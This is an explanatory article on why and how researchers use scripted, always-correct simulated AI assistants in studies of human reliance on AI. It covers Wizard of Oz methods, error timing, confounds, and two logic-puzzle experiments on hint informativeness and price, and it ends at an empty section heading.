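# Simulated AI assistants that are never wrong in studies of how people use AI

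## What a never-wrong simulated assistant is

Researchers who study how people use artificial intelligence (AI) often replace the AI with a simple program whose outputs they have fixed in advance, and some make every output correct. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) describes one such experiment. A participant has to put six objects in order, using a few logical clues that allow only one order. She gets stuck and clicks a button labelled "Get AI help", which shows her where one of the objects belongs and takes a fraction of a point off her score. The researchers set up the program to give only true hints to everyone in the experiment. She does not know this, because the instructions told her only that AI help would be available and would lower her score.

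A *simulated assistant* is a program that participants believe is an AI, but whose outputs the researchers fixed beforehand. It is a *never-wrong assistant* if every output is correct, whether or not participants know this.

Only the assistant is simulated. A real participant decides when to ask for help and how long to keep trying alone. Some research simulates the person instead. *The Oz of Wizard* (2009) argued for testing robots against simulated humans. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) uses language models as the users and compares published results from people with the models' decisions about whether to rely on an answer or look it up.

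### Scripts, hidden operators and live models

A researcher can put either a script or a person behind the help button. In the *Wizard of Oz* method, a human operator (the "wizard") secretly does some or all of the work that participants believe a machine is doing. According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz* (Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves, 2020), the method appeals to researchers because they can watch people use a system before anyone knows how to build it. In the paper's study, 21 people gave spoken orders to a robot vacuum cleaner. A researcher sat in the same room with a laptop, appearing to observe but actually controlling the robot.

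Researchers still use the method even though capable AI is now easy to get. In *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?* (2023), a researcher in a separate room played the part of a language-model assistant for data analysis. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), a researcher watched participants' shared screens, decided when to interrupt, and sent messages in the assistant's name. Sometimes a language model drafted those messages and the researcher edited them before sending them.

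A human operator can respond to requests that nobody foresaw, but operators differ from one another, and the same operator can be inconsistent. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), the researchers hired five customer-support professionals to play a chatbot. They gave the operators feedback on trial conversations to even out their performance, hid from them which version of the experiment each participant was in, and moved them at random between versions. A script needs none of these precautions, since it follows the same rule for everyone. But the task must be narrow enough for the researchers to anticipate every request, which is one reason these experiments tend to offer a single button and a single kind of hint.

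Some studies combine a script with a human operator. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants faced moral choices alongside an "AI" whose robotic voice came from prerecorded messages. A hidden confederate played the messages in a predetermined order and controlled their timing.

The remaining option is a live AI system, such as a language model that generates a new answer for each participant. Participants then use the kind of system the researchers want to learn about, but the researchers have to measure how often it was right, whereas with a script they would decide this in advance. Both approaches are common. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people judge when to follow AI advice. Fifteen used actual AI systems and seven used simulated ones.

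### Accuracy, informativeness, trust and reliance

An assistant's *accuracy* is the share of its outputs that are correct, so an assistant that gives nine true hints out of ten is 90 per cent accurate. *Informativeness* is how much of the solution one correct output reveals, and it can change while accuracy stays the same. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave one group of puzzle-solvers an assistant that revealed the position of one object, and another group an assistant that revealed the positions of three. Both assistants were 100 per cent accurate, but the second left people less to work out.

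*Trust* is what people believe or feel about the assistant's dependability. Researchers usually have to measure it by asking participants, for example, whether they agree with the statement "I can depend on this assistant". *Reliance* is the act of asking for the assistant's help or adopting its answer, which a computer can log. If a participant clicks for help on six puzzles out of ten, those six clicks are reliance, regardless of how much trust she reports afterwards.

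Trust and reliance are loosely connected. Lee and See argued in *Trust in Automation* (2004) that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or its situation too unpredictable, for people to understand fully. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may have to rely on a system they distrust. High trust can also accompany poor judgement, for example when a person warms to an assistant mainly because it agrees with her.

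Raees and Papangelis define two kinds of mistaken reliance by whether the assistant's advice is correct. *Over-reliance* is adopting the assistant's answer when it is wrong. For example, the square belongs in fourth place, but the participant puts it third because the assistant did. *Under-reliance* is rejecting the assistant's answer when it is right. For example, the assistant correctly puts the square fourth, but the participant leaves it third because she prefers her own reasoning. Some researchers use "over-reliance" more broadly, to mean relying on a system more than its performance warrants. The narrow sense is easier to count. Under that definition, nobody can over-rely on a never-wrong assistant, because it never gives a wrong answer to adopt.

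### What an experiment can show about causes

In the experiment that varied the price of help, Wu and colleagues fixed the assistant's accuracy at 100 per cent to rule out quality as a *confound*, something that varies along with the factor under study and could itself explain the results. For example, if people who paid less for hints asked for more of them, the lower price may be the reason, but if the cheaper hints were also better, their quality could explain the result too.

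Even careful studies can have confounds. In *Whom Do We Trust?*, Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023) had 48 people answer questions about wilderness survival over a messaging platform, with advice from either a chatbot or a human called Hugo. A researcher posed as both, sending messages from one script so that only the presentation would differ. Participants followed the chatbot's advice 64 per cent of the time and Hugo's 31 per cent. However, the chatbot's replies arrived in about two seconds, while Hugo's took about twelve because the researcher typed most of them by hand. Hugo also varied his phrasing more and made small typing errors. Amiot and colleagues acknowledge these differences. Participants may have followed the chatbot more often because they thought it was a machine, or because it replied quickly and without typos.

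*Random assignment* guards against another confound, which is differences between the people in each group. If participants could choose between cheap and expensive hints, the people who expected to struggle might all pick the cheap ones. Assigning them at random spreads skill and patience about evenly across the groups, on average. The experiment on the price of help began with an *unassisted test*, a measurement of performance taken before the assistant is available or after it is removed. The groups worked at much the same rate on this test, so a later gap was unlikely to come from one group having started out better.

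The lottery doesn't account for differences that come with the treatment, such as Hugo's typing speed, or for what participants later choose to do. One such choice is the *solo share*, the fraction of time on a problem that a participant works before asking for help. Wu and colleagues found that people with a higher solo share improved more, but they caution that this is only an association. Participants chose their own solo share, so patient people may both wait longer before asking and learn more from the puzzles, with neither causing the other.

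The caution matters because the researchers want to identify the *behavioural mechanism*, the process by which a factor changes what people do, as well as the effects. In the puzzle experiments, a possible mechanism is that people use help instead of reasoning for themselves, and so get less practice. Randomly assigning the price of help can show that a lower price leads to more requests, but the researchers need further evidence to show why people then learn less, if they do.

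An experiment has *internal validity* to the extent that it shows a cause at work among its own participants and under its own conditions, for example that a lower price made them ask for more hints. It has *external validity* to the extent that the finding holds elsewhere, for instance for a student doing homework with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong and costs nothing per question. A tightly controlled experiment can show what caused its own participants' behavior without showing whether the same would be true of the student. Raees and Papangelis accept simulation as an established research strategy, but they doubt that unrealistic systems reproduce how real AI and its users behave. Wu and colleagues list variation in accuracy and more realistic settings, such as education and professional training, among the topics future studies should examine.

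### From hidden typists to AI advice

Researchers were simulating machines before the technique was called Wizard of Oz. Porcheron and colleagues point to work on airline ticket machines in the 1970s. *The Wizard of Oz* (Green and Wei-Haas, 1985) traces the technique's formal beginnings to a communications laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, where a researcher conceived it in 1975 and it was known as "experimenter in the loop". The paper also describes the first publicly presented example, a "listening typewriter" at IBM. Nobody could yet build a machine that took dictation with a large vocabulary, so people spoke into a microphone while a skilled typist in another room typed what they said, and the words appeared on the speaker's screen.

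The name "Wizard of Oz" came from a graduate seminar. Someone asked what would happen if a participant saw the experimenter behind the curtain, and Jeff Kelley replied that this was what happened to Dorothy. Kelley's *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (1984) describes how the method helped to build a calendar program that understood typed English. At first there was no language software, and the experimenter supplied everything. A partial program then ran in 15 sessions. Kelley stepped in when it failed and improved it after each session, until there was little left to correct. Six more people used the finished program without an experimenter stepping in. It handled between 86 and 97 per cent of their requests correctly, depending on how strictly one counts.

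In studies like these, the operator stood in for a machine that worked. One early label for the method was "The Perfect System", and Porcheron and colleagues note that researchers using it have often aimed for an "optimal system". These simulated systems were precursors of the never-wrong assistant, but the motive was different. The early researchers wanted to find out how people would talk to a good machine in order to build one.

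Research on automation was more concerned with machines that fail. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) varied the reliability of an automated system that people had to monitor, with cockpits in mind. People detected problems very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the automation was, but they could become complacent when they had other work to do. The study provided the first experimental evidence of how this complacency affects performance. A decade later, Lee and See divided failures in how people use automation into *misuse*, relying on it inappropriately, and *disuse*, rejecting what it can do. The terms "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" come from this distinction.

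Studies of AI advice continued both the use of simulated machines and the interest in their mistakes. By the time *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) surveyed experiments in which people make decisions with an AI's help, several research communities were running them with different questions and methods. Simulation suits this work because researchers can set the quality of the advice. In *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, Westby, Radke and colleagues (2024) gave teams a voice assistant that was either helpful or unhelpful and had either a human or a robotic voice. How intelligent and trustworthy it seemed depended on its helpfulness, and the voice made no detectable difference.

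A simulated assistant in a study of AI advice ordinarily makes mistakes at a rate the researchers have chosen, and it has to make some if they want to observe over-reliance. A script can set the rate exactly, since four wrong answers in twenty give an accuracy of 80 per cent for every participant. People who play the assistant themselves find it surprisingly hard to err at a set rate. In *Wizard of Errors*, Jansen and Colombo (2022) asked ten design students to imitate an image-recognition system for a smart kitchen counter, with a display that tracked their accuracy. Told to aim for 50 per cent, the students averaged 59. They were reluctant to err at first, and they preferred mistakes that made sense to them, such as confusing salt with sugar. Mistaking sugar for a carrot felt wrong to them, although a real system might well do it.

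Mirnig observes in *To Err is Robot* that most research on social robots assumes the robot performs faultlessly, even though real robots do not. Researchers often leave this assumption unchecked. Riek reviewed 54 robot experiments with hidden operators, published between 2001 and 2011, and found that only two (3.7 per cent) reported measuring the operator's errors. A robot assumed to be faultless may therefore have made mistakes that nobody noticed, unlike an assistant whose every output the researchers have guaranteed to be correct.

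A never-wrong assistant is a simulated assistant whose error rate researchers have deliberately set to zero. Because it makes no errors, a difference in how often two groups ask for help cannot come from one group having received worse hints. However, researchers also cannot see whether people would have noticed a bad hint or what they would have done next.

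## Deciding whether to fix accuracy at 100 per cent

Real assistants make mistakes, so researchers need a reason to simulate one that never does. Wu and colleagues justify this choice in the paper on informativeness. They argue that early errors can change what participants believe about an assistant, which makes it hard to separate the value of its help from how reliable people think it is.

### How one wrong hint could distort a result

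Suppose researchers want to know whether people ask for help more often when each hint reveals more of the solution. On the second puzzle, the assistant's hint puts the square in the wrong place. A participant follows it and discovers the error when the screen shows the correct order, as it does after every puzzle. She now thinks less of the assistant and works alone on the third puzzle, where she would otherwise have asked for help. The log shows one fewer request, but the researchers cannot tell from it whether she held back because of how much the hints revealed or because one was wrong.

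Good evidence suggests that an AI's errors change users' beliefs. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), participants made predictions with an AI's help and then learned the outcomes. Their trust generally rose over time, but it fell after a task on which trusting the AI had turned out badly, and their predictions on the next task were worse. These analyses were exploratory, but the results are consistent with the example of the misplaced square.

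It is less clear how much a changed belief alters later use. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), participants each worked through 30 problems with a simulated assistant. After every problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. The higher their last rating, the more often they switched to the assistant's answer when it next disagreed with theirs. The correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across three versions of the experiment. However, they were calculated from all participants' decisions pooled together, so they may partly reflect lasting differences between people. Someone who trusts AI in general might give high ratings and follow the advice regardless of the errors she has seen.

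In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants stated a belief, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise the belief. Sometimes the AI contradicted a participant who was nearly certain and who then barely changed their belief, presumably because they thought the AI had made an obvious mistake. After such cases, participants revised their belief on the next task only 10.7 per cent of the time, compared with 22.0 per cent after other cases. But the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance, once the analysis accounted for differences between participants, between rounds and in the advice itself. Participants still moved slightly less far towards the next recommendation. Apparent mistakes can therefore confound a study in principle, but raw figures can make the effect look much larger than it is.

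### Early and late errors

Wu and colleagues base their worry about early errors on an experiment reported in *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024). The 208 participants evaluated 14 legal cases, each before and after receiving advice from an algorithm that erred either early or late in the sequence. Trust fell significantly after both early and late errors but recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that people build up trust while a system performs well, which makes them more tolerant of later errors.

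The result supports the worry, but if people return to their earlier habits within a few cases, one early mistake distorts only part of a session. In the two experiments of *When Algorithms Err* (2023), however, an early error reduced reliance substantially and persistently, while a late one had a smaller and temporary effect. Ortner found that people playing rock-paper-scissors also under-used algorithmic advice, particularly after early errors. Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, concludes that some first experiences anchor people's behaviour and leave them relying too much or too little for a while, but that people become more tolerant of errors as they get to know a system.

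*When Algorithms Err* also reports that the timing of the error no longer had a significant effect when users had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions, which counts against the worry. Participants who decide when to click for a hint have a lot of control over whether they see the advice, though not over what to do with it. Timing may therefore matter less in the puzzle experiments than in Kahr and colleagues' legal cases, where everyone received advice every time.

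Late errors can matter as well. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed each of 364 people 14 images with an AI's classifications. The AI either made no mistakes or made one, on the first image, the last image or a random one. Participants rated their trust once, at the end. Freel and colleagues conclude that trust depends on the timing and severity of errors as well as on accuracy, and they warn that designers could manipulate trust by ending a sequence "on a high note". They also cite conflicting results from research on robots. One study found that failures at the end of a task damaged trust most, while another found that severe errors at the beginning did.

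Part of the disagreement may come from when researchers ask for ratings. When participants give a rating straight after the last image, they remember a late error more clearly than one they saw a dozen images earlier. A designer does not have to settle which kind of error is worse, because either way two participants can use equally accurate assistants and still behave differently if the errors came at different points.

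### Fifteen answers at 80 per cent

Researchers who want an assistant with 80 per cent accuracy could have a computer make each answer right with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. Over 15 answers, participants see 15 × 0.2 = 3 errors on average. The standard deviation, which measures how much this number varies between participants, is √(15 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 1.55. Only a quarter of participants see exactly three errors. About 3.5 per cent (0.8 to the power of 15) see none, so for them the assistant is never wrong. Another 6 per cent see six or more, so for them its accuracy is at most 60 per cent.

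The timing of errors varies too. The chance that the first three answers are all right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent. About 49 per cent of participants therefore see at least one error in the first three trials, when Kahr and colleagues' results suggest an error is most likely to reduce reliance.

If everyone sees all 15 answers, this variation adds noise but does not confound the comparison, because random assignment spreads lucky and unlucky sequences across the groups, just as it spreads skill and patience. With 40 people in each of two groups, about the size of those in the Irvine experiments, the share who see an early error would still often differ between the groups by ten percentage points or more. A larger sample would shrink that gap.

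The problem is harder when help is optional, because the factor under study can change how many errors people see. In Wu and colleagues' experiment on the price of help, people asked for help an average of 6.67 times when it was cheap and 3.33 times when it was expensive. If one hint in five had been wrong, people in the cheap group would have seen about 1.3 errors each and people in the expensive group about 0.7, assuming the errors didn't change how often they asked. A larger sample would not remove this difference, because the low price itself leads people to ask more often and so see more errors.

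### Giving everyone the same errors

Researchers can remove luck from when the assistant errs without making it perfect. For example, they can script it to be wrong on trials 4, 9 and 13 for every participant. Everyone who sees all 15 answers then sees the same three errors, none of them in the first three trials. This is the best reply to the argument for perfect accuracy, and it is enough for many experiments.

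One weakness is that the result may depend on which trials contain the assistant's errors. Srinivasan and Thomason reduced this risk by preparing ten sequences of 30 problems for each version of their experiment, with the assistant's answers set in advance, and randomly assigning participants to them. Every group therefore had the same ten sets of errors, and the result did not depend on a single arrangement.

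Another way to limit the effect of errors is to keep participants from finding out about them. Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues did this with augmented-reality headsets, which overlay digital images on the wearer's surroundings, in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2026). They wanted any difference in reliance to come from how the headset displayed the information, so they gave no feedback after each decision, said nothing about the AI's accuracy, and balanced the order of good and bad suggestions across participants. They also called the AI's outputs "suggestions" to make clear that these could be wrong. This approach would not suit the Irvine experiments, which showed people the correct solution after every puzzle to help them learn, because they would have been able to tell if a hint was wrong.

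A fixed list of wrong trials also works badly when help is optional. If the assistant is scripted to be wrong on puzzles 4, 9 and 13, a participant who asks for help on every puzzle sees all three errors, while one who asks only on puzzle 7 sees none. The researchers could instead make everyone's third hint wrong, but people who ask only twice would never see it. An assistant that is always right avoids this problem because nobody sees an error, however often they ask.

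Fixing accuracy at 100 per cent also lets researchers use every trial to measure the effect of correct help. If the assistant is wrong on three trials out of fifteen, those three show what happens when it misleads people, and researchers have to analyse them separately or leave them out. In a study of learning, leaving them out may not be enough, because a wrong hint could also affect someone's score on the unassisted test at the end. It might teach her a false pattern, or it might prompt her to check later hints more carefully and so give her more practice.

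Fixing accuracy at 100 per cent also simplifies experiments on informativeness, because researchers do not have to choose between holding constant the accuracy of each revealed position and the accuracy of each hint as a whole. Suppose each position the assistant reveals has an independent 80 per cent chance of being right. A hint that reveals one position is then wrong 20 per cent of the time, but a hint that reveals three contains at least one mistake 49 per cent of the time. The researchers could instead make 80 per cent of both kinds of hint entirely correct, but then the individual positions would not be equally reliable.

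Fixing accuracy at 100 per cent removes reactions to errors, but people's experiences of the assistant can still differ. People who ask more often see more correct hints, and may come to trust it more as a result. A correct hint can also be useless. Wu and colleagues report that the assistant sometimes gave a position that the clues had already revealed, which might discourage a participant from asking again much as a mistake would.

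### What the cited precedents show

Both Irvine papers cite earlier experiments with simulated agents to defend their assistant, but in support of different claims. In the paper on informativeness, Wu and colleagues write that researchers often use simulated agents, "particularly in settings where AI is assumed to be fully accurate". They cite two studies from 2022. Panigutti and co-authors studied how explanations affect whether people take advice from a clinical decision-support system. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh studied situation awareness, meaning how well people understand what is going on around them, when an AI advises them. "Fully accurate" is Wu and colleagues' description of these settings, and assuming that an AI is accurate is less strict than scripting every output to be correct.

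The paper on the price of help makes a more modest claim, that earlier work used simulated agents to isolate behavioural mechanisms. It again cites Srivastava and co-authors, along with Gajos and Mamykina (2022), Buçinca and co-authors (2021) and Vasconcelos and co-authors (2023). There is good reason to think the assistants in the last two studies made mistakes.

Liu and colleagues cite Buçinca and co-authors as a model for their own simulated AI, which had an average accuracy of 0.75. The title of the Buçinca paper also refers to reducing "overreliance on AI", which in the narrow sense is possible only if the assistant is sometimes wrong. The evidence that the AI made errors is more direct for Vasconcelos and co-authors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) includes their experiment in a table of earlier research, which describes a maze-solving task with simulated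 advice. The AI gave incorrect predictions with explanations, and the listed outcome is whether people accepted the incorrect prediction.

None of this undermines the Irvine design, which has its own justification, but these two papers are precedents only for simulating an assistant, not for making it perfect. A designer who wants to cite an earlier study in support of perfect accuracy should check its methods section for the error rate, because a simulated assistant can still make errors.

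### Choosing among the designs

| Design | Question it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | How the price, timing or detail of help changes how people use it and what they learn | Researchers cannot see how people handle mistakes |
| Same fixed errors in every group | Whether an explanation or interface changes over-reliance and under-reliance | The result may depend on which errors the researchers chose |
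| Accuracy varied between groups or over time | What reliability itself does to trust, reliance or performance | The experiment needs more participants |
| Live model | How people work with a particular system | Researchers have to measure accuracy and cannot set it |

An experiment by Liu and colleagues used an AI with fixed errors and found a result that could not have appeared with a never-wrong AI. Thirty-two participants had 20 seconds to choose which of four coffee machines in a two-floor building would get them a coffee soonest, given the walk and the queue. In some trials, an AI suggested a machine. A headset displayed the information either on a flat map or as an "X-ray" view through the walls. Liu and colleagues expected the X-ray view to help people judge the suggestions, but participants relied on the AI less appropriately with it, mainly by accepting poor suggestions.

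Readers should check how a reported accuracy was calculated. The 0.75 in this experiment is the average number of points per trial. In each set of eight trials, the AI suggested the best machine five times (one point each), a middling one twice (half a point each) and the worst one once (no points). If only the best machine counts as correct, the AI was right in five of the eight trials, or 62.5 per cent. Both assistants in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments were more accurate, with 71 and 64 per cent of their answers correct.

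Those two assistants also differed in how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. For the more accurate one, a computer picked a confidence level between 50 and 95 per cent for each problem and then made the answer correct with that probability. The other assistant was right less often than its stated confidence implied. A never-wrong assistant is hard to use for studying stated confidence, because any figure below 100 per cent understates its accuracy.

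Researchers who choose fixed errors also have to decide how many to include. Freel and colleagues chose one error in 14 images, citing typical benchmark accuracies of 80 to 90 per cent in a 2024 report. AI has improved a lot since then, so a designer who wants a realistic rate needs a recent figure from a similar task. But a realistic rate leaves fewer errors to study. With one error per person, researchers have only one chance to see whether each participant follows bad advice, compared with about nine at 71 per cent accuracy over 30 problems.

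A study of reliability itself should vary the assistant's accuracy. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2023), in *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, asked people to estimate jail time in 20 criminal cases with advice from a model of either high or low accuracy, whose explanations were either human-like or not. People trusted the more accurate model significantly more. Crossing accuracy with explanation type also let the researchers test whether explanations work differently when the advice is worse. Such tests need large samples, because with participants split equally among four groups, detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size.

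Accuracy can also change during a session. In one experiment in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), the AI's quality dropped partway through. People's performance fell sharply and then partly recovered as they adapted. A study with a constant error rate, whether 20 per cent or zero, cannot show this kind of adjustment.

Using a live model makes a study more realistic but gives researchers less control. After their experiments with simulated assistants, Srinivasan and Thomason ran another with a language model, whose accuracy and confidence they could no longer set. They report that adapting the help to people's trust still had benefits. This order is sensible because they could first use the simulated assistants to see which change in the help made the difference, then check whether it still did so when the errors were real.

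### A decision rule

The designer should first decide whether the research question is about the assistant's mistakes. If she wants to know whether people notice bad advice, follow it or recover from it, the assistant has to give some bad advice. If she wants to learn how reliability affects the way people use the assistant, she should vary its accuracy. Otherwise, she should give every group the same errors. If she wants to know how people fare with a particular product, she should use that product and record how often it is wrong.

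When a study is about something other than accuracy, such as the price or detail of help, researchers should fix accuracy at 100 per cent if participants choose when to ask for help. Otherwise, people who ask more will usually meet more errors. If everyone sees advice on every trial, giving them all the same errors is the better default, because it removes differences due to chance and is closer to what people meet in real assistants. The exception is an experiment on learning, where a never-wrong assistant is worth the loss of realism because a wrong answer could change what people learn.

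## Building the task and the assistant: two logic-puzzle experiments

Researchers who fix an assistant's accuracy at 100 per cent still have to decide how much each hint reveals, what it costs, how often people can ask for one, and whether it can repeat what the puzzle already says. The two experiments from the University of California, Irvine, used the same kind of puzzle, but one varied how informative the hints were and the other varied their price.

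### The puzzle and the three phases

In both experiments, a participant uses the clues to arrange six objects and submits an answer. If it is wrong, the screen shows her how many objects are in the right place, but not which ones, and she can revise it once or leave it. She then sees the correct solution. She earns a point for a puzzle only if all six objects are in the right place.

Wu and colleagues also gave people a pattern to discover. Some objects carry marks that correspond to positions. For example, an object with a horizontal line is more likely to belong in fourth place. People who notice the pattern can solve later puzzles faster, so improvement during the session may come from learning the marks as well as from better reasoning.

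A session has three phases. Everyone first works alone for eight minutes, or longer if they need more time to finish four puzzles. The second phase lasts 20 minutes, and some participants can ask for help during it. The third phase repeats the conditions of the first, and the change between these two unassisted tests measures what people learned. Because people improve with practice alone, a control group never has an assistant. In the informativeness experiment, the median score across all participants rose from 1.89 to 3.35, and without a control group the researchers could not have told how much of the rise was due to the assistant.

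The score is the *reward rate*, the number of correctly placed objects per minute. A participant who places five objects correctly in 75 seconds has a reward rate of four. Because the score combines speed and accuracy, people cannot raise it just by rushing. But it does not show which of the two has changed, so both papers also report them separately.

The main differences were in how the help worked:

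| Design choice | Informativeness experiment | Price experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Positions revealed per hint | One or three, depending on the group | One |
| Price of a hint | 0.2 points, but only if the participant solved the puzzle | 0.1 or 0.18 points, depending on the group |
| Hints allowed per puzzle | One | No limit |
| People analysed | 132 | 124 |

### How much a hint gives away

Six objects can stand in 720 orders (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Without the clues, a hint that places one object would leave 120 possible orders, and a hint that places three would leave six. The clues already determine the whole order, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from a hint. For anyone else, the value of a hint is the work it saves, which depends on what they have already figured out.

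*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) formalises this idea as the *marginal value* of an AI's information, which is how much that information improves a person's decisions beyond what her own information allows. An AI that mostly summarises evidence an expert has already used can be very accurate and still have little marginal value.

The Irvine assistant picked the objects to reveal at random, so a hint could repeat what the participant already knew. Suppose one clue places the circle first. A one-position hint repeats that clue one time in six, while a three-position hint always reveals at least two other positions. The risk grows as the participant makes progress. Once she has placed three objects correctly, half the one-position hints reveal one of those three, but only one in 20 three-position hints reveals exactly those three. A repeated position may reassure her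 if she was unsure, but it doesn't help her place the other objects.

The two groups in the informativeness experiment therefore differed in how often their hints were useless, as well as in how much the useful ones revealed. Researchers could avoid this by having the program choose only among objects the participant has not yet placed correctly, but every hint would then also reveal that she had that object wrong. It would be simpler to keep the random choice, log which objects she had placed when she asked for a hint, and count how many new positions each hint gave her.

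People may not use the information an AI gives them even when it is new. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the information that could have improved people's decisions. The decisions people made alone contained about 15 per cent of it, and those they made when they could see the AI's predictions contained only 30 per cent.

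### Setting a price and a limit

Charging for hints discourages people from asking for help on every puzzle. In the price experiment, each point in the second phase was worth 15 cents, so a cheap hint cost 1.5 cents and an expensive one 2.7 cents. At either price, people could profit by buying a whole solution. Five hints are enough if each reveals a new position, because only one place remains for the sixth object. They cost 0.5 points at the low price and 0.9 at the high price, and the solved puzzle earns one point. Buying a solution this way would lose money only if each hint cost more than 0.2 points.

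The informativeness experiment deducted 0.2 points for a hint, but only when the participant solved the puzzle. If her chance of solving it is p without a hint and q with one, her expected score is p if she works alone and 0.8 × q if she asks. Asking therefore raises her expected score only if q is more than 1.25 times p. Someone who solves nine puzzles in ten unaided cannot gain, since even certain success would earn her 0.8 points, less than the 0.9 she can expect alone. Someone who solves two in ten gains if the hint lifts her chance above 25 per cent. Leaving aside any time a hint saves, the rule gives weaker solvers more reason to ask, which matters when researchers compare people who asked often with people who didn't.

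When people can ask for only one hint per puzzle, their use of the assistant is easy to measure: it is the share of puzzles on which they asked for a hint. Without a limit, researchers can see how much help people want, but the totals are harder to interpret, because five requests could mean one hint on each of five puzzles or five hints that together solve one puzzle.

### One revealed position against three

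Wu and colleagues randomly assigned people to have no assistant (the control group, 42 people in the final sample), one-position hints (47) or three-position hints (43). While help was available, the three-position group had a higher reward rate than the control group (p < 0.10), and the one-position group did about as well as the control group. In the final unassisted phase, the three-position group did not differ significantly from the control group, but the one-position group did worse (p = 0.08).

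A p-value of 0.08 means that if the hints made no difference to learning, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about eight times in 100. Wu and colleagues call this result significant, but researchers conventionally use that word only when p is below 0.05, so the result is better read as suggestive. The lack of a significant difference for the three-position group doesn't show that its hints were harmless, because an experiment with about 40 people per group can easily miss a moderate effect.

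The researchers also split participants into a stronger and a weaker half by their scores in the first phase. With one-position hints, both halves did worse than the corresponding halves of the control group, although the difference was significant only for the weaker half (p < 0.05). With three-position hints, the stronger half reached a reward rate of 5.19 and the weaker half 2.63, a gap of 2.56, compared with 1.46 in the control group (4.82 against 3.36).

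Wu and colleagues conclude that the more informative help widened the gap between strong and weak solvers. But their p-values (below 0.01 with three-position hints and 0.06 in the control group) test whether each gap differs from zero, not whether one gap is larger than the other. With about 20 people in each half of each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference between the gaps.

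Surprisingly, the hints that gave away less seemed to do more harm. Wu and colleagues suspect that these hints interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. Participants rated the one-position assistant 3.44 out of five for helpfulness, against 4.00 for the three-position one, but still asked it for help on 22 per cent of puzzles. On average, they worked alone for 85 per cent of the time they spent on a puzzle, compared with 95 per cent in the control group. On puzzles where they asked for help, they worked alone for 65 per cent of the time and placed fewer objects correctly than on puzzles where they didn't ask.

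This last comparison is weak evidence of an interruption. People are more likely to ask when they are struggling with a puzzle, so they might have done badly on it anyway. Asking also automatically lowers the time figures, because only the time before the request counts as working alone. The low ratings are more informative, since they show that people can find an assistant fairly unhelpful even when everything it tells them is true.

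Wu and colleagues limit their conclusions to short-term effects after brief use of an assistant. They also point out that real problems are often open-ended and that real assistants hold conversations, whereas the assistant in their experiments only revealed positions.

### Heavy users and their matched controls

The largest differences in the informativeness paper are between people who used different amounts of help. Of the 90 people who had an assistant, 24 asked for help on more than 40 per cent of puzzles ("heavy users"), 36 asked less often ("light users") and 30 never asked. Wu and colleagues paired each user with someone who made no requests but had similar speed and accuracy in the first phase. They used *propensity score matching*, which estimates from those first-phase results how likely each person was to become a user and pairs people with similar estimates.

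In the final phase, heavy users took longer per puzzle than their matches (115.5 seconds against 78.3) and placed fewer objects correctly (4.15 against 4.99). Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). Light users were about as fast as their matches and slightly more accurate (4.95 objects against 4.61, p = 0.08).

This comparison can't establish that heavy use held people back, because participants chose how much help to use. The matching paired people with similar first-phase speed and accuracy, but they could still differ in persistence, enjoyment of the puzzles or tiredness. A participant who loses interest halfway through might click for help on every puzzle and then make little effort in the final phase. She would count as a heavy user with poor results even if the hints had no effect on her.

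The first phase was also too short to measure skill precisely, since many people would have finished only about four puzzles. Heavy users are plausibly weaker solvers on average, because in the three-position group the weaker half asked for help on 37 per cent of puzzles and the stronger half on 22 per cent. If so, a non-user who scored as badly as a typical heavy user on four puzzles is more likely than the heavy user to have had bad luck, because non-users are better solvers as a group. She would probably then outscore her match in the final phase even if the assistant had affected neither of them. This effect is called *regression to the mean*, and a longer first phase would reduce it.

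Sorting people by what they did after random assignment can undo the balance that the assignment created. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, demonstrate this with an experiment about a judge. Some participants, chosen at random, learned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. Overall, this reduced people's willingness to keep her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among people who felt politically close to the judge, it seemed to raise willingness by 0.26 points. The news had changed who felt close to her, so the researchers were comparing a more conservative group with a less conservative one.

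If the assistant is always right, wrong hints cannot explain why heavy users did worse. But whatever led them to ask for more help may also have made them do worse.

### Cheap and expensive hints

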